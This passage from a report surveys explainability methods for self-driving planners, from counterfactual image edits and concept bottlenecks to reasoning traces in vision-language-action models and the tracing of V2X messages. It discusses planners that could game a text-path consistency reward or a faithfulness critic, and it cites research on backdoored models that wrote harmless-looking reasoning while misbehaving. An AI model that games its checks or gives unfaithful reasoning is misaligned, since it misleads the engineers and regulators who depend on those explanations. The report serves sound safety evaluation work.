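The optimiser's rules explain only the changes it makes. If it slows the car because a curve is too tight for the planned speed, that rule explains the lower speed. If it leaves the path alone, an engineer learns only that the path broke none of its rules. The rules do not show why the network produced that path, and Aranjuelo and colleagues concede that the planner gives no explicit output about why it predicted a decision.

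The rules they describe for this planner concern drivability. A separate concept, for AITHENA's robotaxi work, would check proposed paths for collision risk and for accelerations close to the limit of tyre grip, and switch to a fallback system if a path failed. By Bovens's definition, the primary system was never accountable, although Aranjuelo and colleagues write that it is "not accountable anymore" after the switch. The manufacturer has to answer for both systems and for any rule it left out. A log of which rule changed which path would help it do so.

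### Changing the picture until the decision changes

Visitors to the Wuppertal demonstrator edit an image by hand to see which edits change the detections. Counterfactual methods automate this by searching for the smallest meaningful change to an image that reverses a decision.

The search can't simply adjust pixels. Networks are sensitive to faint patterns that people can't see, so the smallest pixel change is usually meaningless noise. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), avoid this by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. A segmentation network first labels every pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on. An encoder then summarises the appearance of each class in a vector z_c. The method adjusts these vectors to minimise

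L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ · Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖², summed over the classes c.

G is the generator, S the label map, M the network under study and z_c⁰ the original appearance. The term L is small when the network gives the opposite decision y, and the sum is small when little has changed. The constant λ, set to 0.3, balances the two.

For example, turning a traffic light green might give a decision loss of 0.10 and a squared distance of 1, for a total of 0.10 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.40. Turning the light green, switching off the brake lights ahead and repainting the road might give a loss of 0.02 and a squared distance of 4, for a total of 0.02 + 0.3 · 4 = 1.22. The first total is lower, so the search would change only the light.

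Jacob and colleagues tested STEEX on a network that decides from one image whether a car can move forward or should stop. STEEX reversed the decision in more than 99.5% of cases. Its images were also more realistic than those of an older method, scoring 58.8 against 141.6 on a standard measure where lower is better. Most edits were reassuring because they changed relevant details, such as traffic lights or brake lights. But when STEEX could change only the traffic light, the network switched to "move forward" even though a stopped car was blocking the way. Green or red gleams on building facades could also reverse the decision. A saliency map might have highlighted the facade without showing that the colour mattered.

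STEEX keeps every object in place, so it can't test whether the network would have stopped if the van had been closer. It also tends to change all the cars in a picture when only one matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds a scene from 40 "blobs", most of which correspond to individual objects. Each blob has a position, size, shape and rotation, plus a vector for its appearance. The method first finds blobs that reproduce the original picture, then searches for a small change to them that reverses the decision. Its penalty adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which favours changing only a few objects. The user can also restrict the search to one object.

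Zemni and colleagues then tested whether the pictures help people understand a network. They trained one to decide whether a car can turn right, but deliberately let cars on the left also affect its answer. Twenty participants saw images and the network's decisions, and another twenty also saw the counterfactual pictures. Both groups then predicted the network's answers for new images without help.

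| Group | Predicted the network's answer | Noticed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 52.5% | 0% |

The researchers had planted the fault, as with the blue dots used to test D-RISE, so they knew what participants should find. They used a crude measure of whether participants noticed it, counting those who used the word "left" in a written answer. About a third of the participants given counterfactuals still missed the fault.

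The driving networks in these two studies only label single pictures, either with permitted actions or, in one OCTET experiment, with drivable areas. They don't plan a path or use earlier pictures. A counterfactual picture also shows only one change that would reverse the decision, and there may be many others. If the car in the van scene braked because of the radio message, a search for edits to the camera image might still find one that stops the braking, such as removing the van, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the van was the reason. The generated pictures also differ slightly from the originals in unintended places, so an engineer should first check that the unedited reconstruction produces the original decision.

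### Simulating what else could have happened

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) account directly for time and other road users. Their method, CEMA, returns to a moment before the decision and simulates many ways events could have gone. It draws on a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors correlate with the outcome.

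Suppose the car in the van scene uses a planner that CEMA can handle, with the cyclist from the roadside message on its object list, and the passenger asks why it braked. CEMA would proceed as follows:

1. Go back to a point before the braking.
2. Simulate 100 continuations in which the cyclist and the driver behind behave in different plausible ways and the planner responds.
3. Mark the runs in which the car brakes hard.
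4. Fit a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicts the braking from what the others do. Large weights indicate likely causes.
5. Compare the average outcomes of runs with and without braking, such as collisions and travel time, to find the purpose of the braking.
6. Turn the top results into a sentence with a grammar program.

The following numbers are invented.

| Cyclist | Runs | Car brakes hard | Collisions |
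|---|---|---|---|
| Rides out of the side road | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Stops at the corner | 40 | 4 | 0 |

If the cyclist rides out, the odds of braking are 57 to 3, or 19. If the cyclist stops, they are 4 to 36, or about 0.11. A logistic regression with this feature alone gives it a weight equal to the log of the ratio of these odds, ln(171) ≈ 5.1. If the car brakes in 31 of the 50 runs where the driver behind slows down and in 30 of the other 50, the feature for that driver slowing down gets a weight of only 0.08. So the passenger would hear that the car braked because a cyclist was riding out.

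The comparison in step 5 can understate or overstate what an action achieves. Gyevnar and colleagues borrow the calculation from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, whereas in CEMA the planner chooses the action. In the example, the car brakes in 61 runs, none of which ends in a collision, and doesn't brake in 39, three of which do. Braking therefore seems to reduce the collision rate by 3/39, or about 8 percentage points. But in runs where the cyclist rides out, every failure to brake ends in a collision. The average hides this because the planner mostly skips braking when it is safe to do so. The order of the purposes also depends on the units, so a difference of four seconds can outrank a difference of 0.08 in collisions unless someone has scaled the two sensibly.

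In four simulated scenarios, including a lane change and a roundabout, CEMA selected causes that agreed with expert explanations. It still did so when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The main causes also stayed the same when they varied the number of simulations between 5 and 100 and when they made the predictions about other drivers less accurate. The experts were the researchers who had designed the planner, so they knew it well but were not independent.

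The planner, IGP2, is the main limitation. It is a search program, not a neural network, and tries sequences of manoeuvres such as "change left" or "stop". CEMA can rerun it in a simulated future because its inputs are positions and speeds. Doing the same for an end-to-end network would require realistic camera and LiDAR data for each of the 100 futures. The car also had complete information about the positions and speeds of the other vehicles in the tests, so they did not cover a hidden cyclist. Finally, CEMA can't separate factors that always occur together. If the roadside unit reports the cyclist in every run, CEMA can't determine whether the car would have braked without the report. That requires extra runs without it.

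### Named concepts between scene and decision

Another approach is to build the reasons for a decision into the network. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each human-named concept applies to a scene, then makes its decision from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) applies this to driving images. One example pairs the labels "Obstacle: car" and "Solid line on the left" with the permitted actions "Stop" and "Right".

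*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) adds a concept classifier to a planner that scores candidate paths. In the original planner, a network turns each candidate into a list of internal numbers, and a reward layer turns the list into a score. The new version, CW-Net, replaces the reward layer with a classifier that estimates the probabilities of concepts such as "Close to cyclist" and "Approaching stopped vehicle", and a new reward layer that calculates the score from these probabilities. CW-Net learns the concepts from scenario labels and the scores from the original planner's choices.

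Suppose the new reward layer were a simple weighted sum, with −5 for "Close to cyclist" and −2 for "Approaching stopped vehicle".

| Candidate path | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.7 | 0.2 | −3.9 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.7 |

The cyclist concept contributes 3.0 points in favour of braking and the stopped-vehicle concept 0.8 against, so braking leads by 2.2 points. "I braked because of the cyclist" would therefore correctly describe this calculation.

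The explanation starts from the concepts and does not show why the classifier assigned them. If the classifier gives "Close to cyclist" a high probability because of the shape of the van's door, the sentence on the screen accurately reports the last step but describes the street incorrectly. The van scene also contains both a stopped vehicle and a cyclist, so a classifier whose probabilities must add up to 1 has to split them between two concepts that both fully apply.

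Which planner is driving also matters. CW-Net's concepts contribute to the decision when it chooses the path. If the original planner stays in charge and CW-Net only imitates it, the concepts describe CW-Net, which could reach the same choice for different reasons.

Developers have to decide which concepts to include, and no list covers everything on a road. The 2022 model therefore adds concepts that the network learns without labels. These can capture what the developers left out, but someone then has to interpret them. Concepts such as "the cyclist has been slowing down for two seconds" also require a sequence of images, but *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) notes that researchers had hardly evaluated concept bottlenecks on sequences.

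### Looking for features inside a trained network

Two studies from 2026 search existing end-to-end planners for concepts instead of prescribing them. The difficulty is that one number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a list of d internal numbers, x, as a combination of a larger number of learned patterns:

x ≈ D · z.

The columns of D are the patterns, and the entries of z are their strengths. Training minimises the difference between x and D · z while allowing only a few entries of z to be above zero at once. Researchers then look at the scenes where a pattern is strongest and try to name it.

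Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that uses one front camera. They grouped patterns that tended to be active together and found four large groups, corresponding to turning left, turning right, driving straight slowly and driving straight fast. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although accuracy for right turns was only 86.4%.

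The 98.3% reveals little about how the planner reads the street, because the planner receives the intended route as an input. Finding the route inside the network shows only that the method can recover something known to be there. Gagvani and colleagues recognised this and ran 9,000 images with different combinations of route and past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the patterns, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The route and past motion accounted for the remaining two thirds or so. This split depends on how different the chosen routes and motions were, but it fits the warning about causal confusion. Gagvani and colleagues also cite findings that a planner can do well in open-loop tests using little more than the car's own past motion.

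Strengthening or weakening single patterns made the planned path shift sideways, curve or brake in a predictable way. Editing a traffic light or stop sign in the image also changed particular patterns. These tests are more informative than the grouping because they show effects and not just correlations.

Motzkus and Bernhard go a step further and connect patterns to separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of a path. They first estimate the influence of pattern i on score f as

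(∂f/∂z_i) · (z_i − average of z_i).

If a pattern has a value of 0.9 in this scene and 0.1 on average, and the score falls by 2 for each unit increase in that value, the pattern's estimated effect on the score is −2 · (0.9 − 0.1) = −1.6. The estimates for the most influential patterns are then checked by setting each pattern to its average and recalculating the score. If the score barely changes, the estimate was misleading.

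They report that suppressing patterns linked to errors improved collision avoidance, compliance with traffic lights and staying on the drivable area, without retraining. This suggests a way to correct a fault like the van door once engineers have found the pattern behind it. Suppressing a pattern because of a few bad scenes would be risky, since the same pattern might be useful elsewhere. The patterns' names are the least certain part of both studies. People choose each name by looking at the scenes that activate the pattern most, so a pattern called "cyclist ahead" could actually respond to narrow streets.

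### Readable planners or better explanations

In their 2024 review, Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted explainable AI for driving into five uses: interpretable design, interpretable surrogate models that imitate an opaque one, monitoring, auxiliary explanations and validation. They combined these in SafeX, a conceptual framework meant to deliver explanations to users while keeping the AI safe. Developers still have to decide how much of the planner itself should be interpretable.

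In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand directly. In a concept planner or a rule check, the explanation is a step in the calculation, so it can't contradict that step. Engineers can also use it to find what needs fixing. AITHENA's team, for example, could see that its optimiser needed a rule about route boundaries. With an opaque planner, they would have had to retrain the network and hope that it learned the rule.

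The other side can reply that a readable planner isn't automatically safe. Its list of concepts may omit something important, and it still depends on a perception module that nobody can read. If that module mistakes the van's door for a barrier, the rule "brake for barriers" gives a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. If an opaque planner hit fewer cyclists, a city would have good reason to prefer it. Gyevnar and colleagues add that complex models often can't be understood by inspecting their internals, so CEMA works from their behaviour.

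Collision rates could decide between the two, but neither AITHENA's evaluation nor the two 2026 studies compare a readable planner with an equally well-trained opaque one. Until a study does, it seems sensible to write rules for whatever engineers can state exactly, such as road boundaries, red lights and tyre grip, and to let a network propose paths within them. These rules won't reveal that the network relies on a brake light or a reflection on a facade. To find such cues, engineers need to change the input or the network's internal patterns and observe the result. An approval authority could also ask a manufacturer to plant a known fault in a copy of its planner, as Zemni and colleagues did, and show that its engineers can find the fault with their explanation method.

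## Explanations in language and reasoning traces

Heat maps and internal patterns are of little use to a passenger, who would probably prefer an explanation in a sentence. Software that writes such a sentence is now easy to build, but it is much harder to ensure that the sentence accurately describes how the network driving the car made its decision.

### Reasons written by onlookers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained a network to explain another network's driving in words. To get training examples, they paid people to write reasons for recorded human driving. The resulting dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), has 6,984 dashcam videos totalling more than 77 hours, with over 26,000 annotated actions. The annotators knew US traffic rules and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They wrote what the driver did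 ("The car is moving into the left lane") and, separately, why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

These reasons are guesses by onlookers. If the driver had changed lanes to reach a petrol station, the annotator would still have written about the school bus. The reasons are also partly predictable from the action. When two annotators described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.72 on a standard measure of text similarity, while a reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.72. A program given only the fact that the car stopped can therefore often be right by writing "because the light is red".

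Kim and colleagues distinguish rationalisations, which justify an action after the fact without using the internal state of the controller (the network that drives), from introspective explanations, which draw on that state. They produced both kinds using a controller that predicts acceleration and changes of course, and assigns attention weights to regions of the image. A second network receives the controller's output and generates the explanation as a sentence.

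For rationalisations, the second network chose its own image regions. To tie the sentence to the controller, they tried two methods. In "strong alignment", the text network had to use the controller's attention weights. In "weak alignment", it had its own weights but paid a penalty for departing from the controller's:

L = λ · Σ α_i · ln(α_i/β_i), summed over the image regions i,

where α_i is the controller's weight, β_i the text network's weight and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller gives a traffic light 0.8 and a shop window 0.2. If the text network gives them 0.5 each, the sum is 0.19. If it reverses the controller's weights, the sum is 0.83.

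In one clip, for example, the controller's attention was on a slow car ahead. The aligned networks generated explanations that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned network missed that car and generated "because it's turning to the right". Human judges then rated explanations for 250 clips.

| Text network | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% |
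| Weak alignment | 66.0% |

The best and worst results differ by only nine clips, too few to rank the methods with any confidence. The judges also rated how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful, so an onlooker's guess can score well. Even the aligned sentences are only as faithful as the attention weights behind them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a region with high attention may have no effect on the driving.

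Later datasets, such as BDD-OIA, made the reasons more specific. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, BDD-OIA covers complicated scenes and focuses on the objects that influence the decision.

### Models that write and drive

Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it, so the sentences could not affect the driving. Newer models generate text before driving actions. They start from a vision-language model, which turns image patches and pieces of words into tokens. It then predicts one piece of text at a time, adding each to its input before predicting the next. Basic training raises the probability the model assigns to the example texts, whether or not they are true.

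A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the car. Many of these models write a reasoning trace, which is text presented as the steps that led to the answer. Whether the trace can affect the path depends on how the model's parts connect. AutoVLA writes its reasoning first and then adds movement tokens to the same sequence, so the reasoning is part of the input for the path. In OmniDrive, the part that plans the path does not use the written reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that text and path can both come from the same visual features without the text causing the path.

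NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lies between these designs. In its main experiments, the model receives images from two front cameras and a record of the car's motion over the past two seconds. A vision-language model writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian on the crossing. A smaller network, called the action expert, then produces an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert can use the internal values that the language model computed for the images, the motion and the text.

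The action expert starts from random noise and corrects it in ten steps:

a_(t+0.1) = a_t + 0.1 · v(a_t, o, R),

where a_t is the current version of the plan, o the camera and motion data, R the written reasoning and v the correction that the network predicts. If one acceleration starts at a random value of 1 m/s² and should end at −3, the ideal v is −4, and each step lowers the value by 0.4.

The text R can influence the path because it is in the formula. But the formula also includes o, the camera and motion data, and the network might learn to compute the path from that data alone.

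### What the reasons added to Alpamayo's driving

NVIDIA found earlier collections of driving explanations too vague ("be cautious"), too superficial ("sunny weather") or dependent on events that happened later in the video. For its own dataset, called Chain of Causation, it used a stricter procedure:

1. Select a 20-second clip in which the driver makes a clear decision.
2. Mark a key moment, typically half a second before the car reacts.
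3. Using only the two seconds before that moment, list what could have influenced the decision.
4. Use the next six seconds to identify the decision, choosing from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering.
5. Write a sentence that links the decision to the listed causes.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA considers it essential that people verify about a tenth of the data, and it uses vision-language models such as GPT-5 to label at scale. GPT-5 also graded a sample and scored the structured reasons 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. Its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time, but using the same model to write and grade labels could hide errors it makes in both roles.

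The procedure stops annotators from citing later events, but they still have to infer the driver's reasons. It also limits them to causes they can find in the recording. In the van scene, no camera on the car shows the cyclist before the braking, so a careful annotator would have to mark the cause as unobserved. If careless annotators blamed the van often enough, a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

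After training the model to imitate these examples, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for reasoning that another AI model rates as close to the reference text, and the second is for a safe, smooth path close to the human driver's. The third is for consistency between the text and the path. Software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" and gives 1 point if they match the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%.

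The consistency reward checks whether the action described in the text matches the car's action, but not whether the stated cause is correct. If the car brakes for the van's door and the text reads "slow down for the cyclist", the model still receives the reward. The model can also increase its reward by changing its text to match the path, even if the text has no influence on the path.

To test how giving reasons affects driving, NVIDIA trained otherwise similar models to produce a path alone, a path with short action labels, or a path with reasons. The table gives the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the best of six predicted paths over six seconds.

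| Test | Path only | Action labels | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, small model, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes, small model, route given | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasons improved the results in every row, by 1.6% in the first and almost 13% in the last. Action labels alone gave about half of the improvement in difficult scenes and nearly three quarters in the larger model, so much of the benefit may come from naming the manoeuvre rather than explaining it.

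These are open-loop results, and a real car must choose among its six predictions before it knows which is best. The simulator results are therefore more important. In 75 difficult scenes, the model with reasons left the road 35% less often than the path-only model and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. But the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car.

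None of this shows that the model uses its text while driving. Learning to produce reasons may have taught the network to focus on the right things, and it might then drive just as well with the text switched off.

### AITHENA's reasoning log

AITHENA used a vision-language model to describe traffic and flag risks, but not to drive. Aranjuelo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an image from the front camera and a bird's-eye view of the scene. They instructed it to return a structured file in JSON, a format that other software can read, with fields for

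- pedestrians and bicycles, and whether they are on the road or the pavement
- the state of any traffic lights
- the level of risk and a description of the hazard.

The fields can trigger icons and alarms on a screen, which also shows the model's "thought process" as text. GPT-4o recognised pedestrians, traffic lights and some dangerous situations without extra training, but only when pedestrians were clearly visible and not too far away. Aranjuelo and colleagues give no error rates. They note that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, and that the images would need to be anonymised before the model processed them.

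Wijbenga and colleagues describe combining such a model with a formal ontology, a fixed vocabulary of things and the relations between them, so that "pedestrian", "road" and "is crossing" mean the same thing in every report. The model's general knowledge helps with things outside an ordinary detector's training data, such as an unexpected animal. The fixed format lets other software respond, for instance by starting a safety procedure.

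The "thought process" becomes a reasoning log, in which an operator might read that the risk is medium because a pedestrian is crossing while the car is moving forward. The researchers recommend a more detailed log that records each step of the reasoning, including where the pedestrian is, that this position is on the road, and that the risk of a collision is therefore high. They also considered dividing the task among several AI agents that would check the input and output, but did not build this.

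In the project's first account of the log, in July 2025, Aranjuelo and colleagues listed it as a strength for transparency and named no transparency weakness. In the second, in October, Wijbenga and colleagues wrote that the log "cannot be considered as a sufficient technical explanation of the model's decision". The later judgement is better because GPT-4o produces the log the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the set-up compares the log with the computation that led to the risk rating.

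The structured fields are easier to trust because software can check them. If the file records a pedestrian on the road and the LiDAR detects nobody there, one of the two is wrong. An ontology can also reveal contradictions, such as a pedestrian recorded on the road and the pavement at once, but it can't show that the pedestrian was the reason the model rated the risk as high. Since GPT-4o doesn't plan the car's path, even a faithful log would explain only the on-screen warning and not why the car braked.

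### Editing the text and the scene

Researchers can test a written explanation by removing the input it is supposed to depend on. In DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues asked twelve vision-language models questions about driving scenes, using clear images, degraded images or no images. The models often gave plausible answers without usable images, relying on general knowledge and clues in the questions. A fluent description of a street is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

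DriveBench tests a model's answers to questions but not the link between its words and its driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests this link in four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers kept the images the same, replaced each model's reasoning with an edited version and measured how far the path moved.

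Any change in wording might move the path slightly, so they also had another language model paraphrase the original reasoning. The effect of an edit is

Δ = (shift caused by the edit) − (shift caused by the paraphrase).

If reversing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.8 metres on average and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, blanking the cameras moved the path by between 2.4 and 3.3 metres on average. The table gives the results as percentages of that distance.

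| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

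Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. For both models, the presence of normal-looking text in the usual place seems to matter much more than its content. Rewriting the decision had no more effect on ORION than paraphrasing it.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its reasoning changed the path no more than rewording it did, while all three changes of meaning moved the path. The model can apparently reach the same decision from the images when the text is missing, but a false text can still mislead it. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design but also went through reinforcement learning. That training may have made the path more responsive to the text, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

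In their second experiment, they used image-editing software to remove the object cited in the model's reasoning, along with its shadows and reflections, and then ran the model again. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. However, the path did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, the text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason to nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The method also tests only objects cited in the text, so it would miss a van door that affected the braking but was never mentioned.

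They then compared each model's unedited text with its own path, counting only scenes where the text gave the car's direction as left or right.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models appear to perform at about chance level, but the test probably understates their performance because it uses only the end of the path. A car that moves right to pass a truck and then returns to its lane ends up in roughly the same lateral position, and on a left-hand bend it ends up on the left. AutoVLA's score may be too high because the model receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the path.

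The two tables show why agreement between text and path doesn't prove that the text affected the path. AutoVLA's text matches the car's direction very closely, but changing the text's meaning barely changes the path. In earlier work discussed by Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. They concluded that the reasoning may be a by-product of planning rather than a cause.

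*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even more negative result. It inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or its motion history, and the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5. This conflicts with the 14% to 19% that Manalu and colleagues found for the same model. The results may differ because of the inserted texts or because of what each team counted as a meaningful shift, since 19% is only about 0.6 metres on average over the whole path.

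*CausalDriveBench* attributes its result to these models producing text in parallel with the path. Alpamayo does not work this way, because its action expert has access to the text. The more likely explanation is that the action expert gives the text little weight when the images and the car's motion already determine what to do.

It can be acceptable for the text to have only a weak influence on the car's behaviour. If the text wrongly states that the road is clear and the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. A planner that followed every sentence would score well for faithfulness but would be dangerous whenever the language model generated a false statement. A weak influence becomes a problem when a manufacturer presents the text as the reason for the car's behaviour.

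### The case for and against

Explanations written as sentences are attractive mainly because a passenger, a police officer or a judge can read them without training. No other method in use produces explanations for such a wide audience so easily, but being readable does not guarantee that they help passengers in practice.

Language may also help in rare situations. A vision-language model may well have a name for a fallen wardrobe, which a detector with a fixed list of classes does not. Alpamayo's larger gains in difficult scenes fit this argument. However, the *Alpamayo-R1* report warns that a model trained only on examples may invent causes that are not in the scene, and an unusual street is a likely place for this.

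Engineers can search text easily. They could search a million trips for cases where the car braked hard and the text mentioned a barrier, then look at the images. The object-removal results support this use, because the text did change with the scene. But if the car brakes for the van door while the text mentions only a cyclist, a search for van doors will miss the case.

One objection to explanations in language is that their errors are hard to notice. An engineer can see that something is odd when a saliency map highlights a shop window, but a false sentence about a cyclist reads as smoothly as a true one. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during the drive whether the path matches the stated reasoning. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene ("pass the truck on the left"), while the path is only a list of positions, so the monitor also needs the truck's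 position. The check could catch a car that announces a stop and keeps going, but not one that stops for a different reason than the one it gives.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* raises another objection, that long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. NVIDIA keeps the texts short and reports that Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds from input to path in a test vehicle. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.1 metres in that time, which seems acceptable. Developers can save more time by training a model with reasoning texts and not generating them on the road, but then there is no explanation to record.

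The most serious objection is that text can reassure people when it shouldn't. *Drive the Thoughts* cites research in which models with a hidden, deliberately planted fault misbehaved while writing harmless-looking reasoning, so a safety team that relied on the text would have approved them. One response is to train for faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a planner on about 100,000 driving scenes with equal rewards for an accurate path, faithful reasoning, as scored by a separate critic model, and the correct format. Unlike imitation, this method makes faithfulness a training target. But a planner can learn to score well with the critic without reasoning faithfully, so developers should still edit the text and the scene after training to see what changes.

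## Explaining decisions that rest on information from other vehicles and the road

Removing an object from a camera image can show whether a driving model reacted to it, but in the van scene the image contains no cyclist to remove. The only sign of one is the roadside unit's message, which the car can't check with its own sensors until the cyclist comes out from behind the van. By then it may be too late to start braking.

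Wijbenga and colleagues conclude from AITHENA's work on decision-making that a car may not need to explain itself as long as it drives in a comprehensible, human-like way. An explanation may help when the behaviour is not intuitive. One possible case they give is a decision based on V2X information, such as a hidden road user or when a traffic light will change. This example is persuasive because a passenger can see the reason for most braking through the windscreen, but can't see this information.

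The explanation has to name the source of the information. "Braking for cyclist" would suggest that the car had detected the cyclist itself. With "Roadside camera reports a cyclist behind the van", the passenger can understand why they cannot see the cyclist. To display that message truthfully, the software must keep track of the source of its data on each object.

### How a message enters the car's picture of the road

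Roadside units and vehicles can share what they detect in collective perception messages, which list objects with their positions and speeds. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) describes how a receiving car merges this list with its own detections. The merged list separates connected objects, which broadcast their own position, from non-connected ones. If the car's sensors miss a cyclist who has no transmitter, the car depends entirely on detections by other vehicles or roadside units. Cars with cheap sensors gain most from these messages but are least able to check them.

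The car stores the merged list in its local dynamic map. The standard version has four layers, from permanent features to fast-moving ones:

- roads and lanes
- landmarks and roadside equipment
- temporary conditions, such as roadworks
- moving road users.

*Multi-Layered Local Dynamic Map for a Connected and Automated In-Vehicle System* (Taddei, Visintainer and Stoffella, 2024) describes a map with two added layers, built as a graph database, which stores objects and the links between them. This form suits explanation well, because links could connect the cyclist to the message that reported the cyclist, and that message to the roadside unit. According to Aranjuelo and colleagues, the AITHENA team produced no map results after an early report and shifted to describing scenes with a vision-language model.

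The project did develop a way to trace how sources combine. IDIADA's object-level fusion software, which computes the conflict score between sensors, also records how far each sensor shifts the estimated position of an object. The shift is

Δx = K · r,

where r is the measurement minus the prediction, and K, the Kalman gain, is larger when the measurement is more certain than the prediction. Suppose the software expects the cyclist to be 12 metres from the junction and the roadside unit reports 10. With a gain of 0.8, the estimate moves by 0.8 · (−2) = −1.6 metres, to 10.4. The log would attribute all of that shift to the roadside unit and none to the car's own sensors, so an engineer could see at once that the cyclist's position rests on radio messages alone.

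IDIADA tested the software with a car's own radar and camera, not with received messages. For one tracked car, the radar's corrections were small and steady, while the camera's were larger and more variable. A screen overlays each sensor's detections on the fused result and shows uncertainty as ellipses. Aranjuelo and colleagues concede that interpreting the statistics takes expertise and that heavy computing loads may limit real-time checks.

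The conflict score would be a poor defence against a false report. An invented cyclist who moves at constant speed matches the software's predictions almost perfectly, so the score stays near zero. The car's camera doesn't raise the score either, because a camera that detects nothing supplies no measurement to compare. The software would need a separate check of whether the van blocks the camera's view of the reported position. Detecting nobody there is evidence against the report if the view is clear, but means very little if the van is in the way.

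The car also needs the time when the roadside camera took its measurement, not just the time the message arrived, because a cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the roadside unit's clock is half a second wrong, the car will misplace the cyclist by 2.5 metres.

To trace the braking back to its cause, an investigator would need roughly the following data.

| Data to keep | What an investigator could check |
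|---|---|
| Sender's certificate and signature | Which device sent the message, and whether anyone altered it |
| Times of measurement, sending and receipt | How old the information was when the car used it |
| Stated position error and confidence | Whether the car relied on the report too heavily |
| Original source of the detection | Whether two reports came from the same camera |
| Car's own detections and blocked areas | Whether the car could have confirmed the report |
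| Influence on the fused object, and the planner's response | Whether the message could have led to the braking |

To show that the message caused the braking, engineers would still have to replay the recorded data without it.

A local dynamic map doesn't preserve this history. Wijbenga and colleagues note that it needs frequent updates and has to delete old entries to stay fast, and they recommend common retention rules that balance efficiency against accountability. The cyclist's entry may be lost soon after the car has passed unless a recorder in the vehicle copies it first.

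### How far to trust a message

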